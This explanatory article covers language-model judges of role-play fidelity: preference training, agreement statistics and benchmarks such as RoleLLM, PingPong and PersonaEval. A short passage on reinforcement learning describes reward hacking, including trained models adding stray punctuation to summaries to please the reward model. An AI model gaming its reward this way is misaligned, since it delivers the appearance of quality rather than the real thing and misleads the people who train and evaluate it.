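# AI models that score each other's performance of a role, and whether their feedback can replace human raters

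## Background: how judgments of answers train and test language models

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to text, and they can do so in a role. A user may ask for answers in the voice of a fictional character, a company may want a patient tutor, and an AI laboratory may train a set of traits into its assistant. Someone then has to decide how well the answers fit the role. At first people did this, but developers now often use a second language model, whose scores help them rank and train models. The model that plays the role is the player, and the model that scores it is the judge. Role fidelity is how well an answer fits the assigned role, as distinct from how good the answer is in general.

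### How a model answers, and how it gets a role

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is usually random, one prompt can produce many different answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, on which the probabilities depend. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

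The easiest way to assign a role is by instruction. The developer puts a line such as "You are Harry Potter" before the conversation and doesn't change the model's parameters. In *Lecture 13* of a course on training language models, the researcher Nathan Lambert judges that this works surprisingly well but is not stable. The alternative is fine-tuning, a further round of training that changes the parameters so that the model plays the role without instruction. Developers call this character training when the aim is to make a chosen set of traits the model's default behaviour. Lambert shows several versions of one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned toward a different personality. When asked where to buy steroids, every version declined, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone.

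### Why open-ended answers need a judge

Some answers can be checked automatically. A sum has one correct result, a program passes or fails its tests, and a short script can check that a reply contains no capital letters. Much of what people want from language models cannot be checked this way. Lambert's example in *Lecture 8* is a pair of poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two leading models of early 2025. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification and question answering. Developers therefore compare answers with each other. Telling a better answer from a worse one is also much easier than writing a good one.

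"Better" can mean several things, though. Suppose a model plays a London physician in 1840, and a patient asks what causes cholera. An answer that names a bacterium in the drinking water is correct, and most people would call it good if it is also clear and useful. But it doesn't fit the role, because no physician knew about the bacterium in 1840. An answer that blames foul air from the gutters is false but fits the role well. A judge may have to decide whether an answer is correct, good, or fits the role, so the instructions have to make clear which.

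A model that judges general quality well may still judge role-play poorly. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available scoring models, nearly all built for general use, on pairs of in-character replies that human annotators had compared. On average, the models picked the reply the annotators preferred in 47% to 71% of cases, while random guessing would get 50%.

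### Training on people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train language models. InstructGPT is the standard historical example. OpenAI first fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on answers that contractors wrote by hand, to give it a reasonable starting point. After this fine-tuning, the feedback procedure has four steps.

1. The developer samples two answers to the same prompt from the model.
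2. A person reads both and chooses one. The two answers and the choice form a preference pair.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many such pairs, until it can give any answer a numerical score.
4. The developer trains the original model to write answers that the reward model scores higher.

Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers at once and had them rank the answers. This saves labour, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each comparison is only relative. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers in a pair may be right, or both wrong, and the model can still learn from the pair.

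The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength r, and that the probability of a beating b depends on the gap between their strengths:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If answer a has a strength of 2 and answer b a strength of 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so a person should choose a in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. With equal strengths the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is about 0.95. As Lambert stresses, adding the same constant to both strengths does not change the probability, so a reward of 2 is meaningful only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

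Elo ratings, used in chess and on public leaderboards of language models, express the same strengths on a different scale. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. Multiplying r by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10 converts it to Elo points, so each unit of strength equals about 174 points. The gap of 1 in the example becomes a lead of about 174 points, and the probability of winning is still 73%.

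To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. For each preference pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. When a scores 1 point higher than b, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if the person chose b. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Both rates are close to the 72.6% rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

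The fourth step is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values. Without it, the model may learn to write text that the reward model scores highly but people find poor, a failure known as reward hacking. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) reports a possible mild case, in which the trained models often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces. The team removed these before people rated the text.

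OpenAI's labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, trained with this procedure, to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This works because the best possible model under the RLHF objective has a known formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how developers can use that formula to rewrite an answer's reward in terms of how much more probable the answer has become since training began, and then put this quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula.

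### Handing the choice to a model

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, instead of a person, chooses between the two answers in the second step. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. The name comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which a model compared answers using a written list of principles.

Lee and colleagues, at Google, gave the judge a prompt containing instructions, a text and two candidate summaries, which ended where the number of the better summary should come next. They recorded the probabilities that the judge gave to the tokens "1" and "2", then swapped the summaries, repeated the question and averaged the results. This produces a split such as 0.6 to 0.4, which keeps some information about how close the comparison was, and the reward model learns to reproduce that split. They also tried a version without a reward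 model, in which the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while the player is training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, if the judge puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the average is 7.5 before rescaling.

The most obvious attraction of using models to label data is that they cost less than people. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, labelling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with a model and $0.67 with a person. One of the datasets they used holds 92,000 comparisons, so labelling it again would have cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people. Their estimate left out the cost of training annotators. The gap has since widened. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of a model's label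 at less than one cent.

Speed matters as well, because preference pairs are most useful when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training. Lambert describes a typical small contract for human preferences as costing about $500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early material unusable. A model can label new answers as soon as they exist, and in any quantity. This let groups that could never have paid for human labels run experiments, and Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* that RLAIF became the default after some early debate. The leading laboratories still buy human preferences and treat them as a competitive advantage.

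### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually check a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Lee and colleagues computed it by converting each of the judge's splits into a choice (0.6 to 0.4 counts as a vote for the first answer) and counting how often that choice matched the human one. People disagree too, so a perfect score is not a sensible target. Human raters in that study agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time on summaries, about as often as InstructGPT's labelers did. A judge that matches one person's choices 75% of the time therefore does about as well as a second person would.

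Agreement rates mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 90% of answers as "in character", and suppose the judge does so at random, without reading anything. They will still agree on 82% of the answers: 81% where both say yes, plus 1% where both say no. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

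A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the person and the judge in the example agree on 85% of answers, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor. If they instead compare pairs in which each answer is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. On that assumption, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers gives a kappa of about 0.45.

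Developers often care less about single answers than about which model is best. Rank correlation can then be used to compare the judge's ranking of the models with the human ranking, on a scale from 1 (identical order) to −1 (reversed order). One common version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, so if the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours, tau is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8. The measure is coarse with so few models, since one such swap lowers tau by 0.2.

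A judge can have high rank correlation with people but low agreement with them on single answers, or the reverse. A judge that picks the better model's answer in only 55 out of 100 comparisons is barely better than chance on any one pair, but over several thousand comparisons it will very probably put the two models in the right order. A judge that is consistently biased toward one model's style may agree with people on most pairs and still rank that model too high, and more comparisons won't correct the error.

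Psychologists who design tests distinguish between reliability, which means that a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity, which means that it measures what it is intended to measure. Lee and colleagues tested one aspect of reliability by swapping the order of the two summaries. Their smallest judge, a 2023 model called PaLM 2 XS, voted for the same position both times in 56% of pairs, so its vote went to a different summary after the swap. Their largest judge did this in 18% of pairs. A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass the swap test perfectly but would not be a valid measure of role fidelity. A high kappa between two model judges does not establish validity either, because both may favour length.

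Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while a model's preference data has little noise but more bias. This is a practitioner's generalisation, and human labelers have biases too, including a preference for flattery. The distinction still matters because collecting more labels from the same source averages out random noise but does not remove a consistent bias.

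## How one model scores another's performance of a role

To score a player, a developer writes a description of the role, asks the player questions, and gives the judge the answers and a set of criteria. The judge's verdict may be a number, a choice between answers or a ranking. Decisions at each step can change the result.

### A lighthouse keeper in 1890

Suppose a developer gives the player this role card, a short description of the character:

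> You are Thomas Pender, 58, keeper of a lighthouse in Cornwall. The year is 1890, and you have kept lights for thirty years. You are proud of your work and gruff with strangers. You know nothing of later events or inventions.

A visitor asks a lighthouse keeper how he warns ships when fog hides the light. One player answers: "When fog takes my lamp, sir, I give the sea another voice. I start the great horn, then send a wireless warning to every vessel within forty miles. In thirty years I have not lost a ship." A second player answers: "Bell. There's clockwork strikes it, and I'm up winding the clockwork every two hours, all night if the fog stays. Not lost a ship yet, whatever they told you."

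The first reply is smoother and more informative. But no lighthouse keeper had a wireless set in 1890, since Guglielmo Marconi only began his radio experiments in the middle of that decade. A judge that receives the card, the question, both replies and four criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 5, might return these scores:

| Criterion | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5 | 3 |
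| Detail | 5 | 3 |
| Personality | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge a keeper could have in 1890 | 1 | 5 |

The first reply scores 10 points for quality and 5 for role fidelity, while the second scores 6 and 9. Each reply's four scores add up to 15, so a developer who looks only at the total sees a tie and doesn't learn about the wireless. Asking the judge for one overall mark is worse, because nobody can see how much weight the judge gave each criterion. *TRACE Bench* (2026), a role-play test from the GameMind Lab of the Chinese company Kuaishou, calls this "criterion entanglement", meaning that fluency, length, theatricality and fidelity blur into a single impression.

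Separate scores help, but a judge may still not assess each criterion independently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of model judges, describes evidence that they often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and that they apply their own reading of a criterion even when the prompt defines it. Quality and fidelity to the role also sometimes conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Oscars of AI Theater*, a survey of role-playing models, give the example of a character who is the user's enemy. The more helpful the player is, the worse it plays that part.

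The developer also has to decide what the judge may rely on. In *PHASE-Tree* (2026), the judge gives one score for consistency with the character's profile and another for fit with the conversation. It must ignore any outside information about the fictional character and must not reward or penalise traits that the profile leaves out. Under such a rule, the role card has to contain everything the developer wants judged, which is why the last sentence of the keeper's card matters. The judge still needs some general history to recognise wireless as a later invention.

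Some developers give the judge a reference answer, an example of a good reply. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) examined a judge's written reasoning as it graded a conversation between two characters from *The Hunger Games*. The judge checked the conversation point by point against the reference, with little independent reasoning, even though the prompt included a warning that the reference might contain errors. Such a judge might mark down a good reply in which the keeper fires a gun because he rings a bell in the reference.

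### RoleLLM: several models in one ranking

In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) built an early large test of role-play using 100 characters from film and television scripts, including Sherlock Holmes and Shrek. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote a description and a list of catchphrases for each character, and the researchers checked them. Models answered each question separately, not as part of a conversation. Some questions were about the character's own story, and others were ordinary requests to answer in character, such as naming five French writers.

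GPT-4 was also the judge. Its prompt contained the character's name and description, the question, and the answers of several models, each labelled with the model's name. GPT-4 had to rank the models on how distinctive their speaking style was and how well it matched the description, and on how much of the character's knowledge and memory their answers contained. The prompt also included instructions to disregard the order of the answers and not to favour certain model names. GPT-4 returned a machine-readable list that gave each model's name, a reason and a rank, in that order. Because a language model writes from left to right, the reason can influence the rank that follows it.

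Two features of this prompt look weak today. It asks the judge to disregard the names, but replacing them with letters would have been safer, since *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* lists a preference for recognisable names among the known biases of model judges. The criteria are also one-sided, because they always reward more distinctive speech and richer knowledge. A player that put a catchphrase in every sentence could do well, and the keeper's wireless could earn credit as a rich detail about his work.

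For their main results, Wang and colleagues compared each model with one fixed opponent, RoleGPT, which was GPT-4 with a role description and sample dialogue in its prompt. They reported how often each model beat it, according to GPT-4 and according to three graduate students. These are the win rates for English-speaking characters:

| Model | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| RoleLLaMA (fine-tuned by the researchers) | 55.8% | 52.0% |
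| Vicuna | 32.0% | 23.4% |
| Character.AI | 31.4% | 30.2% |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| ChatPLUG | 3.8% | 16.4% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Vicuna and Character.AI, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.8. The gaps between models match much less closely. ChatPLUG won about four times as often with people as with GPT-4. In a second test, on ten characters absent from RoleLLaMA's training data, GPT-4 and the students ranked four models in the same order, but Alpaca's win rate was 12.0% with GPT-4 and 28.2% with the students. A developer could have used GPT-4 to choose the best model, but not to estimate how far behind the others were.

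### PingPong: a staged conversation

People usually talk to a character for many turns, and a model may start well and then drift out of the role. Gusev (2024), in *PingPong*, therefore used separate models for three jobs. The player receives a character card and plays that character. The interrogator, OpenAI's small GPT-4o Mini, poses as a user in a set situation, such as trying to convince the character that he is a bot. Two judges, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, then score the whole conversation, and Gusev averages their scores.

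In his first version, one model both asked the questions and scored the replies. He gave this up partly because real users don't know everything on the character card, so the interrogator shouldn't either. Cost was another reason, since a cheap model can ask the questions. The two jobs also need different settings, because more randomness adds variety to an interrogator's questions but only makes a judge less consistent.

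The judges score every reply on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for three statements:

- The player stays in character, and nothing contradicts the description.
- The replies are entertaining and do not repeat phrases.
- The language is fluent and free of errors.

Before giving each score, the judge has to quote from the reply and explain its view, focusing on mistakes. It also flags refusals to play the part. The prompt includes an instruction not to reward length, and Gusev also lowers the scores of models whose typical reply is longer than the median. Eight characters in eight situations make 64 conversations, with 288 scored replies. He tested more than 40 models in English and Russian, and testing one model costs less than $3.

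To check the judges, five people rated 250 English and 265 Russian samples on the same statements. Gusev averaged their ratings and compared them with the judges' scores using Spearman correlation, another form of rank correlation.

| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| In character | 0.460 | 0.435 |
| Entertaining | 0.646 | 0.617 |
| Fluent | 0.250 | 0.529 |
| Overall | 0.604 | 0.612 |

The overall figures overstate how well the judges assessed role fidelity, because the judges agreed with people more closely on whether a conversation was fun than on whether the player stayed in character. The figure for English fluency was low because nearly all the models wrote good English, so there was little difference to score, and because the raters were native speakers of Russian.

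The raters also disagreed with each other. On the English samples, the overall scores of any two raters correlated at 0.22 to 0.55, so part of the gap between judges and people comes from noise in the human ratings. Averaging two judges worked slightly better than using the best single judge, which reached 0.554 in English and 0.550 in Russian. Newer judges can do better, at least on some tasks. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. However, *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether models could recognise who is speaking and concluded that they were not yet good enough to judge role-play.

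Gusev also tested how much the choice of interrogator and judge affects the rankings, by ranking eight players with six different interrogators and then with six different judges. The rankings from different interrogators had an average tau of 0.58, and those from different judges 0.50. The two judges that disagreed most had a tau of 0.14, meaning they put only 16 of the 28 pairs of players in the same order. These numbers are rough because there were so few players, but they give readers of a role-play leaderboard a reason to check which model was the judge.

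### Traits that a question has to bring out

The lighthouse keeper's fluency shows in every reply, but his ignorance of wireless shows only when the conversation tests it. If the visitor talks only about the weather, a player that would have failed the fog question gets full marks. *CHARACTERBENCH* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls traits like fluency "dense" and traits like the keeper's ignorance of wireless "sparse". Four of its eleven criteria are dense: how human the character seems, how engaging it is, and two measures of whether it behaves morally. The seven sparse criteria include memory of the conversation, knowledge boundaries, and consistency with the attributes in the profile.

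For each sparse trait, the researchers choose a fragment of the profile or earlier conversation and write a question to test it. One character's profile places him in 17th-century England, so the user asks whether he is familiar with computers. A player that answers "of course" has failed. The judge also receives the fragment, which shows what the question is meant to test. Having the fragment made a large difference to the judge that Zhou and colleagues trained on human scores. On English tests of conversational memory, its scores correlated with people's at 0.81 with the fragment and 0.33 without it.

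A developer can also steer a whole conversation to test a particular trait. *DMT-RoleBench* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides 996 starting points in Chinese, each with a role, a topic and one of seven purposes, such as testing knowledge boundaries or personality. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote each new question based on the replies so far. The type of role determined which of the fourteen criteria applied. Ten applied to fictional characters, but characters in interactive games were judged only on whether they moved the game forward.

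Their judge, a small model trained on crowd workers' labels, marked each round of conversation as good or bad on each criterion. After one bad round, all later rounds count as bad too, because the researchers reasoned that a disappointed user would probably leave. The final score is the average over every length at which the conversation could have stopped. Suppose the keeper mentions his wireless in the third of five rounds and is otherwise faultless. He scores 1 if the conversation stops after one or two rounds and 0 if it lasts for three, four or five, so his average is 0.4, although four of his five replies were good. For two criteria, displaying knowledge and taking the initiative, one good round instead makes all later rounds count as good, since a character who showed off his knowledge in every reply would be overacting. All seven models that Yuan and colleagues tested did worse as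 conversations grew longer.

*TRACE Bench* turns each role description into a fixed checklist, averaging 27 items. A model posing as the user sees the list and steers the conversation toward untested items without revealing them. It also records which replies settled each item, so a reader can trace a low score to particular lines of dialogue.

The Kuaishou team also checked transcripts of free conversation from another company's role-play test against checklists of this kind. The conversations covered 73.74% of the key points in the role descriptions, while the team's own method covered 99.91% in fewer turns. The team's high coverage is unsurprising, since the model asking the questions was working from the list. The more useful finding is that free conversation left about a quarter of the points untested. A judge with a fixed scoring sheet still has to score those points without evidence,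 a problem the team calls "evaluation blindness".

### One answer, two answers or a list

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes three usual forms of model judging. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer alone, as in PingPong. In pairwise judging, it chooses between two answers, and in listwise judging, it ranks several, as RoleLLM's prompt required. With n answers, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Many developers run each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, which doubles the number of comparisons.

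| Form | Judgments for 5 answers | Judgments for 22 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 5 | 22 |
| Pairwise, one order | 10 | 231 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 20 | 462 |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 |

Pointwise judging takes little compute, and a developer can add a new model without rescoring the old ones. But the scores bunch together. The ten best English-speaking models in PingPong all scored between 4.50 and 4.65 out of 5, with margins of error between 0.05 and 0.09, so the order of many is uncertain. Pointwise scores also tend to shift more when the developer changes the judge or the wording of the prompt.

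In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the keeper's bell next to the other keeper's wireless, and the contrast may make the mistake easier to notice. But pairwise verdicts can contradict each other. A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then no ranking fits all three choices.

Listwise judging, in which the judge ranks all the items at once, needs the fewest calls. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compared it with pairwise judging on 15 engineering items. Pairwise judging took 105 calls, 42 minutes and $0.47. Listwise judging took one call, 98 seconds and $0.02, and its ranking was about as close to the correct one (a correlation of 0.864, against 0.854 for pairwise). It's unclear whether these results would hold for role-play, where each item may be a long conversation and all of them have to fit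 into one prompt.

### Choosing a fixed opponent

A common way to reduce the number of comparisons in pairwise judging is to compare every model with the same opponent, as RoleLLM did with RoleGPT. Ranking 22 models then takes 21 comparisons per question instead of 231. The opponent's answer is called the anchor, and developers often choose a very strong model to supply it.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how rankings depend on the choice of anchor, the one model that all the others are compared with. They took answers from 22 models to 750 prompts, 250 of them for creative writing, and had five judges each compare every pair of answers to the same prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each model, they then built a ranking from only the comparisons that included it, as if it had been the anchor. They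 checked these rankings against the ranking from all pairs and against a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers.

Models from the middle of the field made the best anchors. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the group. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau with the all-pairs ranking was 0.14 lower for o3 than for the best anchor, so using o3 as the anchor put 16 more of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The choice of anchor changed the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Replacing the best of the five judges with the worst, while still comparing all pairs, lowered it by 0.18. The choice of anchor therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of judge, which developers usually take great care over.

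A developer learns little from a very strong anchor, because it nearly always wins. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, and when two models both lose to the anchor, the developer can't tell which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models when their results against the anchor differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with the best choice, o3 Mini. They calculate that a developer needs 617 informative prompts to show reliably that one model is slightly better than another, winning 55% of those prompts. Getting that many would take about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and about 1,370 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

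The same arithmetic applies to RoleLLM's results. GPT-4 judged that ChatPLUG lost to RoleGPT about 96% of the time. If another model had been equally weak, it would also have lost nearly every comparison, and the few wins would have been a poor basis for ranking it against ChatPLUG.

For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs, which takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor. For a longer ranking, they suggest choosing an anchor of middling quality and first testing the choice on a few prompts. In their data, ten prompts were enough to show that the strongest and weakest models made poor anchors. Which models are middling depends on the group, so an anchor that suits today's models will be too weak for better ones. For a test of role fidelity, the anchor also has to be middling at playing roles, and a leaderboard of general quality may not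 show which models meet that requirement.

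## How accurately model judges recognise and grade a role

RoleLLM and PingPong mainly test how well models play roles, and check their judges against human raters as a secondary task. Since 2025, researchers have also built tests of judge models, in which each item has a known answer.

### Recognising who is speaking

*PersonaEval*, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University released in August 2025, treats recognising the speaker as a minimum requirement for judging role-play. The team argues that a judge that can't tell who is speaking may credit a line to the wrong character, and that its opinion of the performance is then worth little.

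Each item is an exchange of two turns. The judge learns who speaks first and has to work out who replies. It receives several candidates, with a description of each, and divides 100% of its confidence among them. An answer is correct if the right candidate gets the largest share. The items form three tracks:

- The literary track has 26,208 exchanges from 771 English novels, with four candidates each.
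- The drama track has 1,658 exchanges from Chinese screenplays, also with four candidates.
- The expertise track has 699 exchanges from a video series by the magazine *Wired*, in which experts explain their subject at five levels, from a child's to a fellow expert's. The five levels are the candidates.

For novels and screenplays, the team chose wrong candidates whose descriptions closely resembled the right one. A line by Ron Weasley may therefore come with Hermione Granger and Ginny Weasley as alternatives. These are some of the results over all three tracks:

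| Judge | Version | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 40.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 33.4% |
| People (on a sample of 50 items) | | 90.8% |

The team kept only items that were hard for one particular model, so Gemini's error rate of about a third can't be applied to ordinary dialogue. They first dropped replies shorter than 25 tokens, such as "Exactly." They then tested Qwen-max, an Alibaba model, on the rest and removed every item where it gave the right answer more than 50% confidence. This left 28,565 of more than 110,000 items. If Gemini would have got 95% of the discarded items right, its accuracy on the whole pool would be about 88%. The real figure is unknown because the paper has no scores for the discarded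 items. The team acknowledges that the filter also selects items that are especially hard for Qwen models and similar ones.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from the two headline numbers. Twenty students each answered 50 items, all chosen from those DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. The team calls this choice conservative, but items that DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong are not necessarily hard for people. The students got 93% right on the 45 items from novels and 60% on the three from Chinese screenplays, about the same as Gemini's 60.3% on the whole drama track. Three items are too few to show anything about drama, so the students' overall score of 90.8% is in effect a figure for English novels.

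Some items also have faults. One, from *Huckleberry Finn*, lists both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as candidates. Another, from *A Storm of Swords*, marks Tywin Lannister as the speaker of a line that the paper's explanation attributes to his son Tyrion. These are two of only five examples the paper discusses, and it's unclear how common such faults are in the rest.

### What helps a judge recognise a speaker

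The two best judges were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Comparing two Alibaba models of the same size gives better evidence that the reasoning itself helps. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 54.0%, while Qwen2.5-32B, which had no such training, scored 37.7%. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning reached only 41.4%. OpenAI's o3-mini is also a reasoning model, but it scored only 41.7%.

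Adding five solved examples to the prompt also raised the score of DeepSeek-V3, a model without built-in reasoning, from 43.3% to 54.1% on the literary track. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning on role-play data made judges less accurate. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro scored 44.9% on novels and 47.6% on screenplays, while the version fine-tuned to play characters scored 38.7% and 34.1%. *PersonaEval* suggests that memorising patterns of role-play may interfere with reasoning. But playing characters is a different skill from judging them, so the result is weak evidence of how training on people's judgments of role-play would affect a judge.

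### Does a judge need to recognise the speaker?

In most role-play tests, the judge's prompt names the character, describes them and labels their lines, so the judge doesn't have to work out who is speaking. For example, a judge grading the role of Thomas Pender, a lighthouse keeper, is told which lines are Pender's and has to decide whether he would say them.

A judge can correctly assess whether a line suits a character and still fail to recognise the speaker, because many lines would suit several characters. If Pender and his assistant might both say "Bell's wound, sir," nobody can tell from the line alone who said it, but a judge can still say correctly that it suits Pender.

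Other items depend on clues that have little to do with the performance. In one, Harry Potter thinks, "Why doesn't Ron understand how important this is?", and the reply addresses Harry by name. A human reader concludes that Ron is answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) assigned 75% confidence to Hermione because the measured tone suited her better. The model failed to follow the conversation, but a label on the line would have prevented the mistake.

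Some *PersonaEval* items do test knowledge that a judge needs. In another exchange from the same series, the speaker recalls something "Mr. Weasley" said. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an 85% probability that the speaker was Ron, although Ron would call his own father "Dad". A judge that makes this mistake might also fail to notice when a model playing Ron calls his father "Mr. Weasley". A low score on *PersonaEval* is therefore some evidence against a judge, but it doesn't show how well the judge grades a role when it is told which role is being played.

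Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly, and with newer models, in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* They gave the judge a personality profile, a conversation and a reply, and asked it to score from 1 to 5 how well the reply fitted the profile. A good judge should score a matching profile and reply above a mismatched pair. In the easy set, the mismatched pairs have opposite traits, such as a curious reply with the profile of a closed-minded person. In the hard set, the traits are different but not opposite, such as an outgoing reply with the profile of an agreeable person. A third set uses fictional characters such as Pinocchio. The table gives the share of comparisons that each judge got right with the better of two prompts, counting ties as half. People rated a sample of 50 groups of replies from each set.

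| Judge | Opposite traits | Fictional characters | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 93.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.4% | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.6% | 89.7% | 69.6% |
| People | 99.6% | 96.9% | 90.5% |

The two best judges notice a gross departure from the role about as reliably as people do, but they're clearly worse at noticing subtle ones. The gap looks much larger on a stricter measure that Li and colleagues also report, which requires a judge to score the fitting reply higher than every alternative in its group. On the hard set, GPT-5.4 did this in 46.6% of groups and people did it in 75%.

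Much of that larger gap probably comes from ties. When a judge can give only whole numbers from 1 to 5, a good reply and a nearly good one will often both get a 4, and the strict measure counts a tie as a failure. The researchers had Qwen2.5, an older open model, separately assess the reply's purpose, its attitude to the other person and its wording. They used the model's token probabilities as scores, which almost never tie. Qwen2.5 succeeded in 68.2% of groups, far more than GPT-5.4, although it got only slightly more of the individual comparisons right (80.9% against 79.1%).

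The answer key for the hard set is also debatable. In one example, a friend congratulates the character on finishing a book. The reply written for an agreeable person is full of gratitude, and the one for an outgoing person is grateful too but includes an invitation to dinner. Under the key, the invitation doesn't fit an agreeable person, but a reasonable reader could think it does.

### RoleRMBench: choosing the better reply

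RoleRMBench, which Ding and colleagues published in December 2025, covers more than personality. Each item consists of a role description, a conversation and two possible next replies, and the judge has to pick the one that people preferred. The items test seven capabilities:

- telling a story, which includes opening it, advancing it and working in the user's ideas
- moving smoothly between scenes
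- staying consistent with the role
- following instructions in character, or refusing them in character
- avoiding unsafe content
- remaining coherent over many turns
- keeping the user interested

Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in natural language processing, compared the replies, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The team kept a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and worse in none, which left 172 of the 1,000 candidate pairs in one pool. Unlike *PersonaEval*'s filter, which left items that were hard for a model, this one left pairs on which people largely agree. After the researchers had evened out differences in writing style, annotators disagreed in only 2.8% of cases. A judge that gets a third of these pairs wrong is therefore missing differences that are fairly plain to people.

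| Judge | Year | Average of seven capabilities | Role consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | 2025 | 88.3% | 80.3% |
| InternLM2 20B reward model | 2024 | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B reward model | 2025 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 65.2% | 65.5% |
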